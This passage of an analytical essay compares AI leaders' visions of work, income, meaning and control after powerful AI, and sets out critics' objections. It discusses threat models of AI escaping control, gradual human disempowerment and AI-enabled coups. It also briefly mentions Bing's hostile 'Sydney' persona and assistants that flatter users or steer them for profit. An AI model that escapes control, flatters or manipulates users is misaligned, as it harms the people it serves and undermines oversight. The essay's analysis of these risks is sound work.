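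The example works only if the AI system's time is scarce. If another system were idle, it could cook the meals without giving up any contracts. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, argued that AI might leave people with well-paid work because computing power is limited. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a repost with clarifications, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain.

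Scarcity also limits wages. An hour of human cooking saves the AI system six minutes, so nobody would pay the cook more than the cost of six minutes of AI time. If an hour of AI time costs $100, the cook can earn up to $10 an hour, and if it costs $1, up to ten cents. In a chapter for the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, derived a similar result for a whole economy. In his model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work.

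Low wages need not mean poverty, because the things AI makes also get cheaper. The cook's ten cents would still buy ten contract reviews. But land would not get cheaper and might well become more expensive, so the cook would mainly struggle to pay rent.

By January 2026, Amodei was arguing that comparative advantage would not save most jobs. If AI is "literally thousands of times more productive" than people, he wrote, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless for AI to trade with them, and wages might be very low in any case. He gave no figures, but the example illustrates his point if the AI system is 500 times faster at both tasks and can review 50,000 contracts or cook 5,000 meals in an hour. Cooking a meal still means giving up ten contract reviews, so trade still makes sense in the textbook theory. But an hour of human cooking saves the AI only 0.72 seconds, so if ordering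 and checking the meal takes it one second, it is better off cooking the meal itself.

Amodei's argument against comparative advantage is strong for work in which customers care only about the result. A faster AI system would also place orders faster, so the cost of the paperwork would shrink along with the benefit of trading, but people would still do the work itself slowly. A cook occupies a kitchen for an hour to make one meal, and the AI system could make 5,000 there in the same time. Unless the cook owns a kitchen, the rent would be far more than the meal is worth. The argument doesn't apply to a restaurant whose customers come because a person is cooking.

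His position changed less than the two essays suggest. In 2024 he already thought that AI would eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage would no longer protect people. He expected the human economy to keep making sense perhaps "a little past the point" at which a country of geniuses arrived. In 2026 he explained why it would stop making sense, and put much more emphasis on how soon workers might be affected.

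### How people might get an income without wages

Amodei wrote in 2024 that once comparative advantage stopped applying, the present economic system would "no longer make sense". He mentioned several possible replacements in a single paragraph. One was a large universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he suspected would be only a small part of the solution. Another was "a capitalist economy of AI systems" that would give people huge amounts of resources through a "secondary economy" based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Those judgements would be "ultimately derived from human values".

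He offered the secondary economy only as speculation. The economy "could be" like that, or it might run on Whuffie, the reputation points that replace money in a novel by Cory Doctorow. People might also still be economically valuable in some way that economists had not foreseen. He said all of these ideas had "tons of possible problems", and some versions could be exploitative or dystopian. He said the section was short because he lacked clear answers. He did not return to the secondary economy when he discussed jobs and income in his two 2026 essays.

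Employers pay for work their business needs, but in the secondary economy an AI system would pay people for activities it judged worth rewarding, such as learning the cello or looking after a parent. A cellist could not bargain over this income, since the system would lose nothing if they stopped playing. People might also start choosing hobbies by what paid best.

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026), people judge the machines instead, through what they buy. AI runs all production, and the system adjusts it to increase consumption, weighted by price. That gives people much more say over what the economy is for, but only in proportion to what they can spend. Someone with no income would have no influence, so society would still have to decide how much money each person should get.

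By June 2026, Amodei had moved to more conventional policies. To slow job losses, he suggested tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance. If a worker lost an $80,000 job and took one paying $50,000, the insurance could pay the $30,000 difference. Wage insurance helps only while there are other jobs to take. If demand for human labour fell permanently, he wanted long-term support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on capital gains or on the relevant companies. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments. A basic income depends on the government continuing to pay it, whereas people with capital accounts would own part of the automated economy, which is the first of Mowshowitz's three ways to get by.

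### Would leisure and chosen projects be enough?

Amodei has consistently been more optimistic about people finding meaning than about their income. In 2024 he pointed out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He said he enjoyed getting better at video games and cycling up mountains, although neither had any economic value. He thought meaning came mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on very difficult projects after AI had overtaken them. In 2026 he added that long after machines became better at chess and Go, people still devote their lives to these games and are revered for it. At Davos, Hassabis pointed to art and extreme sports as things people already do for reasons other than money.

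In *Human life in a post AGI world*, Tyler Cowen expects the stakes to be so high for people alive now that their problem will be an exhausting amount of meaning rather than a lack of it. He thinks total leisure will probably rise eventually but many jobs will still need people, and he reports that AI has so far made him busier.

Chess is a good model for activities that people value for their own sake, but a poor one for work that they value for its results. A climber still wants to climb a mountain even if a helicopter can get to the top first. But a researcher who has spent twenty years trying to cure a disease can't go on trying after AI cures it, though they may be delighted that it's cured. Two of Amodei's own examples of difficult projects, doing research and founding a company, are things people value partly for their results. People could still do both as a game, but some would miss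 being needed.

The best-known evidence that free time can be hard to use comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. In their 1933 study, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers did less once they had more free time. Loans from the village library fell by about half. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a daily timetable, regular company, a shared purpose and social standing as well as money.

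The people of Marienthal were also poor, and they had lost jobs while people elsewhere still had them. In a rich society where hardly anyone worked, being without a job would carry less shame. Swedish lottery winners at least have money, and Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that those who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But winners generally cut back their work only modestly, so they show that people like having money and a choice about work. Nobody has yet observed a whole society with plenty of money and almost no jobs. If Jahoda was right about what jobs provide, then clubs, schools and families would have to supply much of it, and none of the three leaders has said how.

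### Good lives with few choices

People could have comfortable incomes and absorbing hobbies and still lose control of their lives. In January 2026, Amodei asked whether people might be "puppeted" by AI systems that watched their every move and told them "exactly what to do and say at all times". He wrote that such a life might be good in most respects but would lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment.

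This could happen without anyone being coerced or even badly advised. Suppose an assistant's advice on what to eat, which job to take and how to answer an angry friend is always better than what the user would decide alone. After several years, the user will have benefited from following it thousands of times and will have made hardly any decisions independently. Checking for harmful advice would not reveal the problem, because all the advice was good.

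Amodei's remedy is to train models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. Altman puts more weight on what users ask for. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 in September 2025, he promised that it would help users achieve their long-term goals, but said that anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry" could do that too, because OpenAI did not want to be paternalistic. Altman's rule leaves people free to pick up habits they will regret, while Amodei's could produce the puppeteer he fears unless the model treats deciding for oneself as one of a person's long-term interests. A good teacher does this by letting a student struggle with a problem the teacher could solve in a minute, but a company that charges for each answer has less reason to hold back.

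In June 2026, Amodei wrote that meaning, purpose and agency were ultimately more important than providing for people economically. He thought policy could not address them directly and that society as a whole had to work them out. At best, governments could give society more time by slowing job losses and supporting those affected. He is right that no law can give someone a purpose, but governments already influence how much control people have over their lives, through schools, working hours and rules on addictive products. An unconditional basic income would also leave people to choose their own projects, but making it depend on approved activities would bring back some of the problems of the secondary economy.

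### Who earns, who chooses and who sets goals

| Question | Altman | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns? | People in new jobs, perhaps with a compute budget as well | People in new and better jobs | Workers at first; later, most people may need income support |
| Who chooses in daily life? | Users, within broad limits that society sets | People, who will keep some work for humans | People, unless they come to rely on AI for every decision |
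| Who sets goals? | Anyone with ideas and determination | Not specified; his examples are goals for humanity as a whole | People choose their own projects; in one 2024 speculation, AI systems decide which to reward |

Altman promises people the most personal agency, since in his picture almost anyone can direct many machines. He wrote in *Three Observations* that "trending more towards individual empowerment" was important as AGI came closer. His picture is weakest on income, because people who can do more won't necessarily be paid for it. Amodei is the most candid about income and has the most specific policies for it, but in his picture most people eventually live on what others decide to give them. Hassabis describes what humanity could achieve, such as new energy sources and travel to the stars, but says much less about how individuals could influence any of it.

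In September 2025, Altman came close to asking who sets goals for everyone. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. If there were only enough for one of these, someone would have to choose, and "no one wants to make that choice". His answer was to build more data centres. But more computing power also makes bigger projects possible, so there would still be choices to make, many of them by OpenAI.

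## Why do critics say the visions leave open who keeps control?

All three leaders addressed control in 2024 and 2025. Amodei gave it a section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Altman set out two steps near the end of *The Gentle Singularity*, and Hassabis talked about it in interviews. Critics object mainly that the leaders described good outcomes, such as democracies in the lead or superintelligence for everyone, but said little about who would make decisions along the way and even less about who could reverse a bad one.

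### What the leaders proposed

Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would automatically strengthen democracy. AI can help either side in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to dictators. He called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The name came from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up its own AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for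 Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would be better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, in which democracies stayed ahead permanently.

Amodei was also somewhat hopeful about politics inside each country. Democracies with the best AI could keep information flowing into autocracies, and dissidents there could carry an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In democracies, AI might make court decisions more consistent and help citizens find common ground and claim the public services they are entitled to. He did not want AI to replace judges, and he thought governments should not hand over economic policy to it. He admitted that these ideas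 were vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian".

Altman wrote that the best path "might be something like" having developers first solve alignment, so that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long run. The focus would then shift to making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", and he wanted the world to start discussing those bounds soon. He expected plenty of mistakes but trusted society to learn from them quickly.

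Hassabis came closest to naming institutions. In early 2025 he suggested an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries jointly fund. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would watch for dangerous projects, and a body like the United Nations would let many countries help decide how to use the technology. He also told Axios that the people a technology affects should have a say in how companies deploy it (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

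Demis Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, Axios noted, and he was not optimistic. He said that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and that the world seemed to be cooperating less, on climate for example. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign a statement on AI safety at the Paris summit where he was speaking. By July 2026 he was asking for something narrower, a US-led watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

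### Who is "we"?

Altman uses "we" for different groups. When he writes of "what we collectively really want", he seems to mean everybody. When he writes that "we" are building a brain for the world, he specifies that he means the whole AI industry. The industry has offices and budgets and is already building, but there is no forum where people can collectively say what they want.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Mowshowitz asked who would decide what people collectively want, what the broad bounds would be, and how anyone would set them. He complained that Altman called for a conversation but avoided taking part in it. He also asked how superintelligence could be spread beyond any one country when so many people in the industry said that America had to win the race.

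Mowshowitz also called the two steps contradictory. If every AI agent acts on what humanity collectively wants, he asked, how are individual users free? Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to help charge the highest rent tenants will pay. An assistant loyal to the landlord would help, but one that served the collective interest might refuse.

This objection is too strong as it stands. Altman offered a way to combine the two aims by letting users be free within limits that everyone had agreed on. Laws work the same way. A landlord, for example, may usually raise the rent but may not threaten the tenants. But this makes the limits the most important part of the plan, and Altman gave neither an example of one nor a procedure for setting them.

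Matt Yglesias wished Altman would at least name the new policies he had in mind for a richer world. Mowshowitz offered a defence of Altman's silence, part of which he considered strong. The defence is that the world is not that rich yet, and that some of the policies will force people to sacrifice one thing they hold sacred for another. On this view, anyone who takes a side before the choice becomes unavoidable will be attacked and gain nothing, and people could settle such questions later with superintelligent help.

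The defence works well for policy questions, such as how much to tax the owners of data centres, but less well for the question of who should decide. Altman could have said whether elected legislatures, an international body or a vote of users should set the bounds, without committing to a particular policy. Postponing the choice is also safe only if the public still has the power to make it later. Mowshowitz expected the elite of a very rich world to treat less fortunate people rather well, but saw nothing that would force them to.

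A better reason for Altman's restraint is that nobody elected him. If he had published a list of limits for the whole world, critics would have objected to that instead, with more justification. But even without such a list, OpenAI had already decided what ChatGPT would and would not do for the hundreds of millions of people who, by Altman's account, relied on it every day by June 2025. Those rules stay in force until someone with the power to replace them does so.

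### Between the first system and everyone else's

In Altman's plan, wide distribution comes after alignment, so for some period at least one company would have a superintelligence that obeyed it and that the public could not yet use. He does not say how long this period might last or who would supervise the company during it.

Even a short period of exclusive use could matter a great deal if AI speeds up research as much as Altman thought it might. At his more modest rate of ten years' research in one year, six months would produce five years of ordinary progress. The company could direct that research toward medicine, weapons, or extending its lead over everyone else.

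Mowshowitz asked why, given history, anyone should expect the holders of such power to spread it voluntarily. Altman has a partial answer, because AI companies make money by selling access, and competition had already pushed prices down sharply by 2025. A company with a superintelligence would have strong commercial reasons to let customers use it. But it could sell access and still keep control, because it could raise the price, change how the model behaves, cut off a customer, or keep a better version for itself.

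Mowshowitz doubted that people would stay in charge even if AI were distributed so widely that everyone had an equally good system. He pointed out that in chess, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for a few years, until the human no longer added anything. If the same thing happens in business and government, people who leave decisions to their AI will do better than people who don't, and equal access will only mean that everyone faces the same pressure to do so. This is one route to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement. Wide distribution gives people much less protection against a world in which hardly anyone's judgement is needed than it does against a single ruler.

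Alex Komoroske, a former Google product manager who runs a software start-up, had a more immediate worry about distribution. In the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, he pointed to reports that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become a "super-assistant", the main way people would use AI. Such an assistant remembers what its users tell it, and he complained that they could not fully inspect or control those memories. He compared the memories to a dossier, compiled about a person for someone else's use. Whoever holds it can influence what the person reads, buys and believes.

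Komoroske expected OpenAI's business model, rather than bad intentions among its staff, to push the company in this direction, as had happened with social media companies. An assistant that earns money by holding people's attention will tend to flatter them, then steer them towards sponsored content, and finally nudge them into habits that suit the company. This incentive is weaker when users pay by subscription, because the company gains less from an extra hour of a subscriber's attention than from an extra hour in front of advertisements. Altman had himself used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, but he treated the danger as a technical problem to solve, whereas Komoroske attributed it to how the company makes money.

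He identifies a gap in Altman's second step. Cheap and widely available superintelligence could still come from a single supplier, just as nearly everyone in a city can get cheap water from one company. Only the phrase "not too concentrated" counts against a monopoly, and Altman did not say how much concentration would be too much.

Komoroske conceded that a few companies might have to run the models because of their cost, but he wanted people's personal data kept separate. Users would share the computing infrastructure, but nobody else could see a user's memories, and the user could move them intact to a rival service. This proposal is more specific than anything in Altman's post, and an outsider could check whether a company was following it. It would make users much freer as customers, but it would not give them a say in what the remaining suppliers build or help them if all the suppliers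 behaved the same way.

### Who could overrule a benevolent AI?

In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, discussed the 1967 Richard Brautigan poem from which Amodei took his essay's title. The poem inspired Californian hobbyists in the 1970s who disliked IBM's giant computers and wanted small, cheap machines that would give ordinary people more power. Barak thought that to a reader in 2026, the title instead suggested what he called a benevolent dictator, a powerful AI that loves humanity and cradles it.

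Barak's main evidence was Amodei's passage on a secondary economy, in which AI systems would decide what to reward people for. He thought this made the AI a parent and everyone else its children. He also asked whether the company that owned the data centre or the AI itself would rule the "country of geniuses". Scaling made this question more urgent because AI systems were becoming larger and more expensive, whereas computers had become smaller and cheaper in the hobbyists' time. If only a few organisations can afford AI systems, those organisations may keep most of the earnings.

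The word "dictator" is unfair to the essay as a whole. Barak acknowledges that the passage is speculative, and Amodei thought it wrong to force AI's benefits on people who wanted to opt out. Amodei also wrote that he disliked how AI leaders talked like prophets, and that it was dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world".

Amodei's safeguard was that the AI systems' judgements would ultimately derive from human values. A good parent's decisions also derive from concern for the child, but the child cannot appeal against them. Amodei left out what someone could do if the AI applied those values badly.

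Barak argued that even an excellent model personality is no substitute for democracy. He wrote that the United States had lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, even though its presidents had not all been saints or geniuses. He expected some people to reply that safety requires one trusted government, company or AI to be in charge. He accepted that the risks were real, but said that some of the threats that led to past losses of freedom were real too. Soviet spies existed in the McCarthy period, and terrorists existed when the US National Security Agency built the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. He thought the loss of freedom had not been worth it in either case.

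Barak works for Anthropic's main rival and wrote the post after a discussion with Altman, although he said the views were his own. His alternative is also incomplete. He wanted developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start but did not explain how. Mowshowitz found much the same gap in Altman's plan. Giving more people access to powerful AI puts more checks on any one of them, but it also increases the number who might misuse it, a risk Barak treats briefly. Hassabis raised this risk with Axios when he asked how to stop "bad actors" from repurposing openly available systems.

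### The entente as a race

Amodei's entente drew criticism within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, called it a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either finishes (Tegmark, 2024). He thought this was true of a race to AGI because researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also thought that if the democracies scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety.

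Whether racing makes sense depends heavily on the odds of keeping control, as can be shown with a simple calculation that neither man makes. Suppose that racing causes China to race too, that each side has an even chance of winning, and that an American government considers losing to China as bad as losing control of AI. If hastily built AGI escapes control 90% of the time, racing turns out well for that government in only 5% of cases, so holding back is better if the chance that China would also hold back is above 5%. If AGI escapes only 10% of the time, racing turns out well in 45% of cases, and that chance would have to be above 45%.

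Tegmark and Amodei could agree about China and still disagree about the entente, because Tegmark is much more pessimistic about controlling AI. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought this was their main disagreement, and suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than a loss of control.

Tegmark proposed that governments encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. He compared this to the approval of medicines and wanted a numerical standard, just as regulators already require a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours. Each country would adopt such rules in its own interest, as it does for aircraft, and then coordinate with others.

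Under this plan, a national regulator could overrule a developer, but the plan depends on China and the United States both deciding that AGI is too dangerous to build. Tegmark also claimed that tool AI could deliver almost everything people are excited about. Amodei would dispute that, since his hopes for medicine depend on AI that does a biologist's entire job.

Other critics accepted the aim and asked how the entente would work. In January 2025, Arena Magazine called the plan "woefully under-specified". Even with a superintelligence, somebody would have to build new weapons to destroy an enemy's missiles, and the Pentagon would have to buy them much faster than it usually does. Rivals had also copied the best models quickly, which makes a lasting lead doubtful. Above all, the magazine wondered how China would react to an openly declared plan for permanent American dominance, and whether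 carrying it out might start a war.

Amodei kept the idea in his 2026 essays, and the criticism continued. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in Current Affairs, faulted him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to defend itself and another takes this as preparation for an attack. It said the word "entente" recalled the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War. It also objected to sorting countries by how they govern themselves, since a government can repress its own citizens without threatening its neighbours, and a democracy can invade other countries. It considered the United States the more aggressive of the two powers.

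Ryan (2026) raised a more practical objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published on the Toda Peace Institute's website. An engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, so somebody has to check what happens outside them, and countries are unlikely to admit inspectors from a club that excludes them. In the nuclear age, countries formed alliances, but rivals also joined a shared treaty and inspectorate. Ryan admitted that inspection is harder for biology and software. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He took this as a reason to start designing a system early, but it is also a reason to doubt that Hassabis's inspectorate would have been quick to set up.

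The best defence of the entente is that somebody will probably lead in AI whether or not democracies try to. Anthropic has argued that dictators have always needed human police and informers, who can refuse orders, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. If so, an authoritarian government that gained the lead might never lose power. The company argued that elected governments should set the rules. Voters can at least remove these governments, which is more of a check than most alternatives offer.

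This defence justifies having a coalition more than it explains how to run one. Amodei did not say which countries would qualify, how they would vote, or whether governments or companies would control the AI. Most members would depend on American companies and therefore on whoever governed the United States. If an American president stopped respecting elections, that president would control the coalition's superior military power. Amodei acknowledged that democracy and autocracy would still compete within each country, but he mainly answered that better health and education and free information should help democracy win.

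### Inevitability and consent

All of these questions assume that somebody will build superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects to that assumption. His 2026 book *Obsolete* is about what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the attempt to build machines that produce labour and so make people unnecessary. In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, Lovely wrote that the huge sums behind the project are the best reason to think both that it might succeed and that nobody can stop it. He had to persuade himself that it could be stopped, and was convinced by the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control, and by the rapid growth of public concern about AI.

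Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, describes a man who takes the problems that stump his team to Claude. It bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, though he doesn't mind getting the answer from a machine.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argued that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his essay. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that a "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

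The charge that lab leaders treat AI as inevitable fits Altman's wording better than Amodei's. Altman opened his essay by announcing that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing can return. Amodei left people a great deal of influence over how powerful AI arrives, but almost none over whether it does. He wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, but that the risks are not predetermined and people's actions can greatly change them. In January 2026 he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

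He said market forces made this inevitable. The argument is reasonable for a single company, because if Anthropic stopped, its competitors would carry on. It is much weaker for governments, which can change the rules for every company in a market. The leaders of the largest companies are also a large part of the market forces they describe.

Lovely's example of the nuclear freeze campaign supports him only in part, because the campaigners wanted to halt the arms race and got treaties that only limited it. Nuclear weapons also had few owners and no paying customers, whereas millions of people would notice if they lost their AI tools. An article from the Hoover Institution entirely rejects the contrast between Amodei's hopes and Lovely's warnings, arguing that people will decide what AI means by how they use it. That is true of tools people can stop using, but it is less reassuring for workers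 whose employers choose the tools, and it doesn't address Lovely's fear of machines that need no users.

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres went further and called the effort a form of tyranny. Torres argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had never asked the public whether it wanted their systems, even though their own leaders thought those systems might transform or destroy society. Torres wrote that the companies promise a flourishing democracy after superintelligence arrives while denying people a vote on whether to build it. Torres attributed this to an ideology that values a future of digital "posthumans" above living people. The complaint about consent does not depend on that theory, since people can reasonably want a say whatever the builders' motives are.

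Some of the evidence is weaker than Torres suggests. Torres presents the "renaissance of liberal democracy" as something Amodei promises, but in Amodei's essay it depends on everything going well. Torres also predicts that voters would probably end the development of more powerful AI. A Glassdoor survey cited by Truthdig found that 53% of American employees viewed AI negatively and 43% positively, and a Pew survey found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, but neither survey asked whether companies should stop. The claim that the companies never sought the public's views is also not quite true, since Amodei mentioned that Anthropic had worked with the Computational Democracy Project on ways to combine citizens' opinions. But such exercises address how AI should behave or help people agree, not whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

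Altman expects AI to lead to a new social contract, and someone who signs up for a chatbot has not agreed to one. The companies' defenders could reply that nobody voted on the car or the internet either, and that people show what they want by what they use. That is a fair defense of an ordinary product, but a new social contract would also apply to people who never use AI.

The most damaging item in Truthdig is a remark Altman made to *The New Yorker* in 2016. He said that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, and that if he were not involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Torres calls the remark an outright lie, but it described a plan, and people abandon plans for many reasons. Still, Altman understood the question of consent in 2016 and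 had a procedure in mind, whereas by 2025 he was offering only a conversation.

### Omission or deference?

Amodei and Altman wrote essays about what AI could do for people, and such essays don't have to set out a system of government. Amodei said that everything in his could easily be wrong and that readers should treat it as a starting point for experts in each field. A company that prescribed the political order of the 2030s would have been far more alarming than one that left it vague.

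This is a good defence of leaving the public's choices to the public, since the lab leaders had no authority to make them. Altman was right not to set the broad bounds himself, and Amodei was right to leave the design of a new economy to a wider debate. In his interview with Axios, Hassabis also left others to work out what the world after AGI should be like.

But only the companies could give some of the missing answers. Altman could have said who would be allowed to use OpenAI's first superintelligence, who outside the company could order it to stop, and whether OpenAI would wait if society had not agreed on any bounds by then. Public discussion cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on what OpenAI is willing to commit to. His silence on them is a serious omission in an essay where he declares that the takeoff has started.

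Amodei also described the entente too thinly. He presented his ideas about income after AGI as guesses, but he recommended the entente as a strategy, and governments would have to begin carrying it out before powerful AI arrived. He should have given some account of who would lead the coalition and what would happen if a member stopped being a democracy.

Hassabis left the question of who keeps control least open in principle, because the inspectorate and multinational body he proposed could overrule a company. But he doubted that countries would cooperate in time, and he did not say what Google would do if they created neither.

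## How could people lose control even if AI systems follow instructions?

Companies and governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and keep order, and this dependence gives people much of their influence. If AI systems that follow instructions replaced people in these roles, that influence could pass to whoever gives the instructions, or people as a whole could lose it. Three groups of researchers made versions of this argument in early 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a gradual loss of influence that nobody plans. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), expect governments to neglect people as some oil states do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power on purpose.

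### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. They define an economy or a state as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying. A government that relies on income tax loses revenue when its workers are ill or poorly educated, and a ruler whose soldiers have families in the capital will hesitate to shell it. Kulveit and colleagues think these unplanned pressures may matter more than elections, and that people underrate them because no society has ever gone without them.

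Competition then pushes people out. A firm that checks every AI decision by hand will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Copying an AI worker takes only computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules for their staff, but have few such obligations for software. Expectations also speed up automation. A student who thinks AI will soon do most accounting will study something else, so firms will find fewer accountants and automate sooner. Managers who would rather keep their staff can't do so for long if rivals undercut them, and governments face similar pressure from other countries.

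Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms mostly make what people want. People can spend mainly because they earn wages. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, firms would turn to other customers, including other automated firms. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, automated industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

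States could change in the same way. Unlike human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, automated forces would not refuse them, a risk that Anthropic has also pointed out. Elections might continue, but if AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians who voted on them and then carried them out, voters could replace the politicians without changing much.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep harmful ones going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour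 in a model from Meta. Kulveit and colleagues describe the harm as small. The example is also weak evidence that people are losing control of culture, because journalists and amused users did much of the spreading.

Losing control of one of these systems makes it harder to keep control of the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens now rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have protected themselves from the market by relying more on a government that has less reason to listen to them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits lobbying for more automation, as tobacco companies once spent theirs influencing governments and public attitudes.

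David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, summarised its central idea to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This argument is more convincing about lost influence than about the paper's worst case, in which disempowerment ends in human extinction. Extinction would require automated industries to demand nearly all available land and energy, and every government to fail to reserve enough for its citizens.

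### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax has reason to build schools, because educated workers pay more tax, while one funded by oil needs only enough workers to extract and ship it. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

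Like oil, AGI would need enormous amounts of capital and pay mainly the few who controlled it. As AI replaced workers, governments would collect less from wages and more from AI companies and the firms that used their products. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like this.

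They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and it can't staff an army or a tax office. They also don't think a preference for human service would save many jobs. Parents may want human teachers, but a government with no use for an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

Income from natural resources doesn't determine how a government treats its people, as two of Drago and Laine's own examples show. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each kept the same autocrat throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the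 comparison, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government whose AI could detect plots early and whose drones could defeat an uprising.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the country took political control of its oil wealth through heavy state involvement in production and a tax system that guaranteed the state a large income. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Stanford University's energy research programme PESD calls the process "messy and political", but Norway's system of government was strong enough to restrain the national oil company at several important moments.

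Drago and Laine warn that few countries can copy Norway, because it was a stable democracy with honest and capable officials before it found oil. But they also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Many of the countries adopting AI fastest are already democracies, so on this evidence they have a reasonable chance of avoiding it too.

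Norway's oil never made its citizens unnecessary. About 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, and people still teach its children, run its ministries and serve in its army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall while it needs its citizens for nearly everything else, but no country has tested what happens when a democracy no longer needs them.

### Wages can hold up while labour's share disappears

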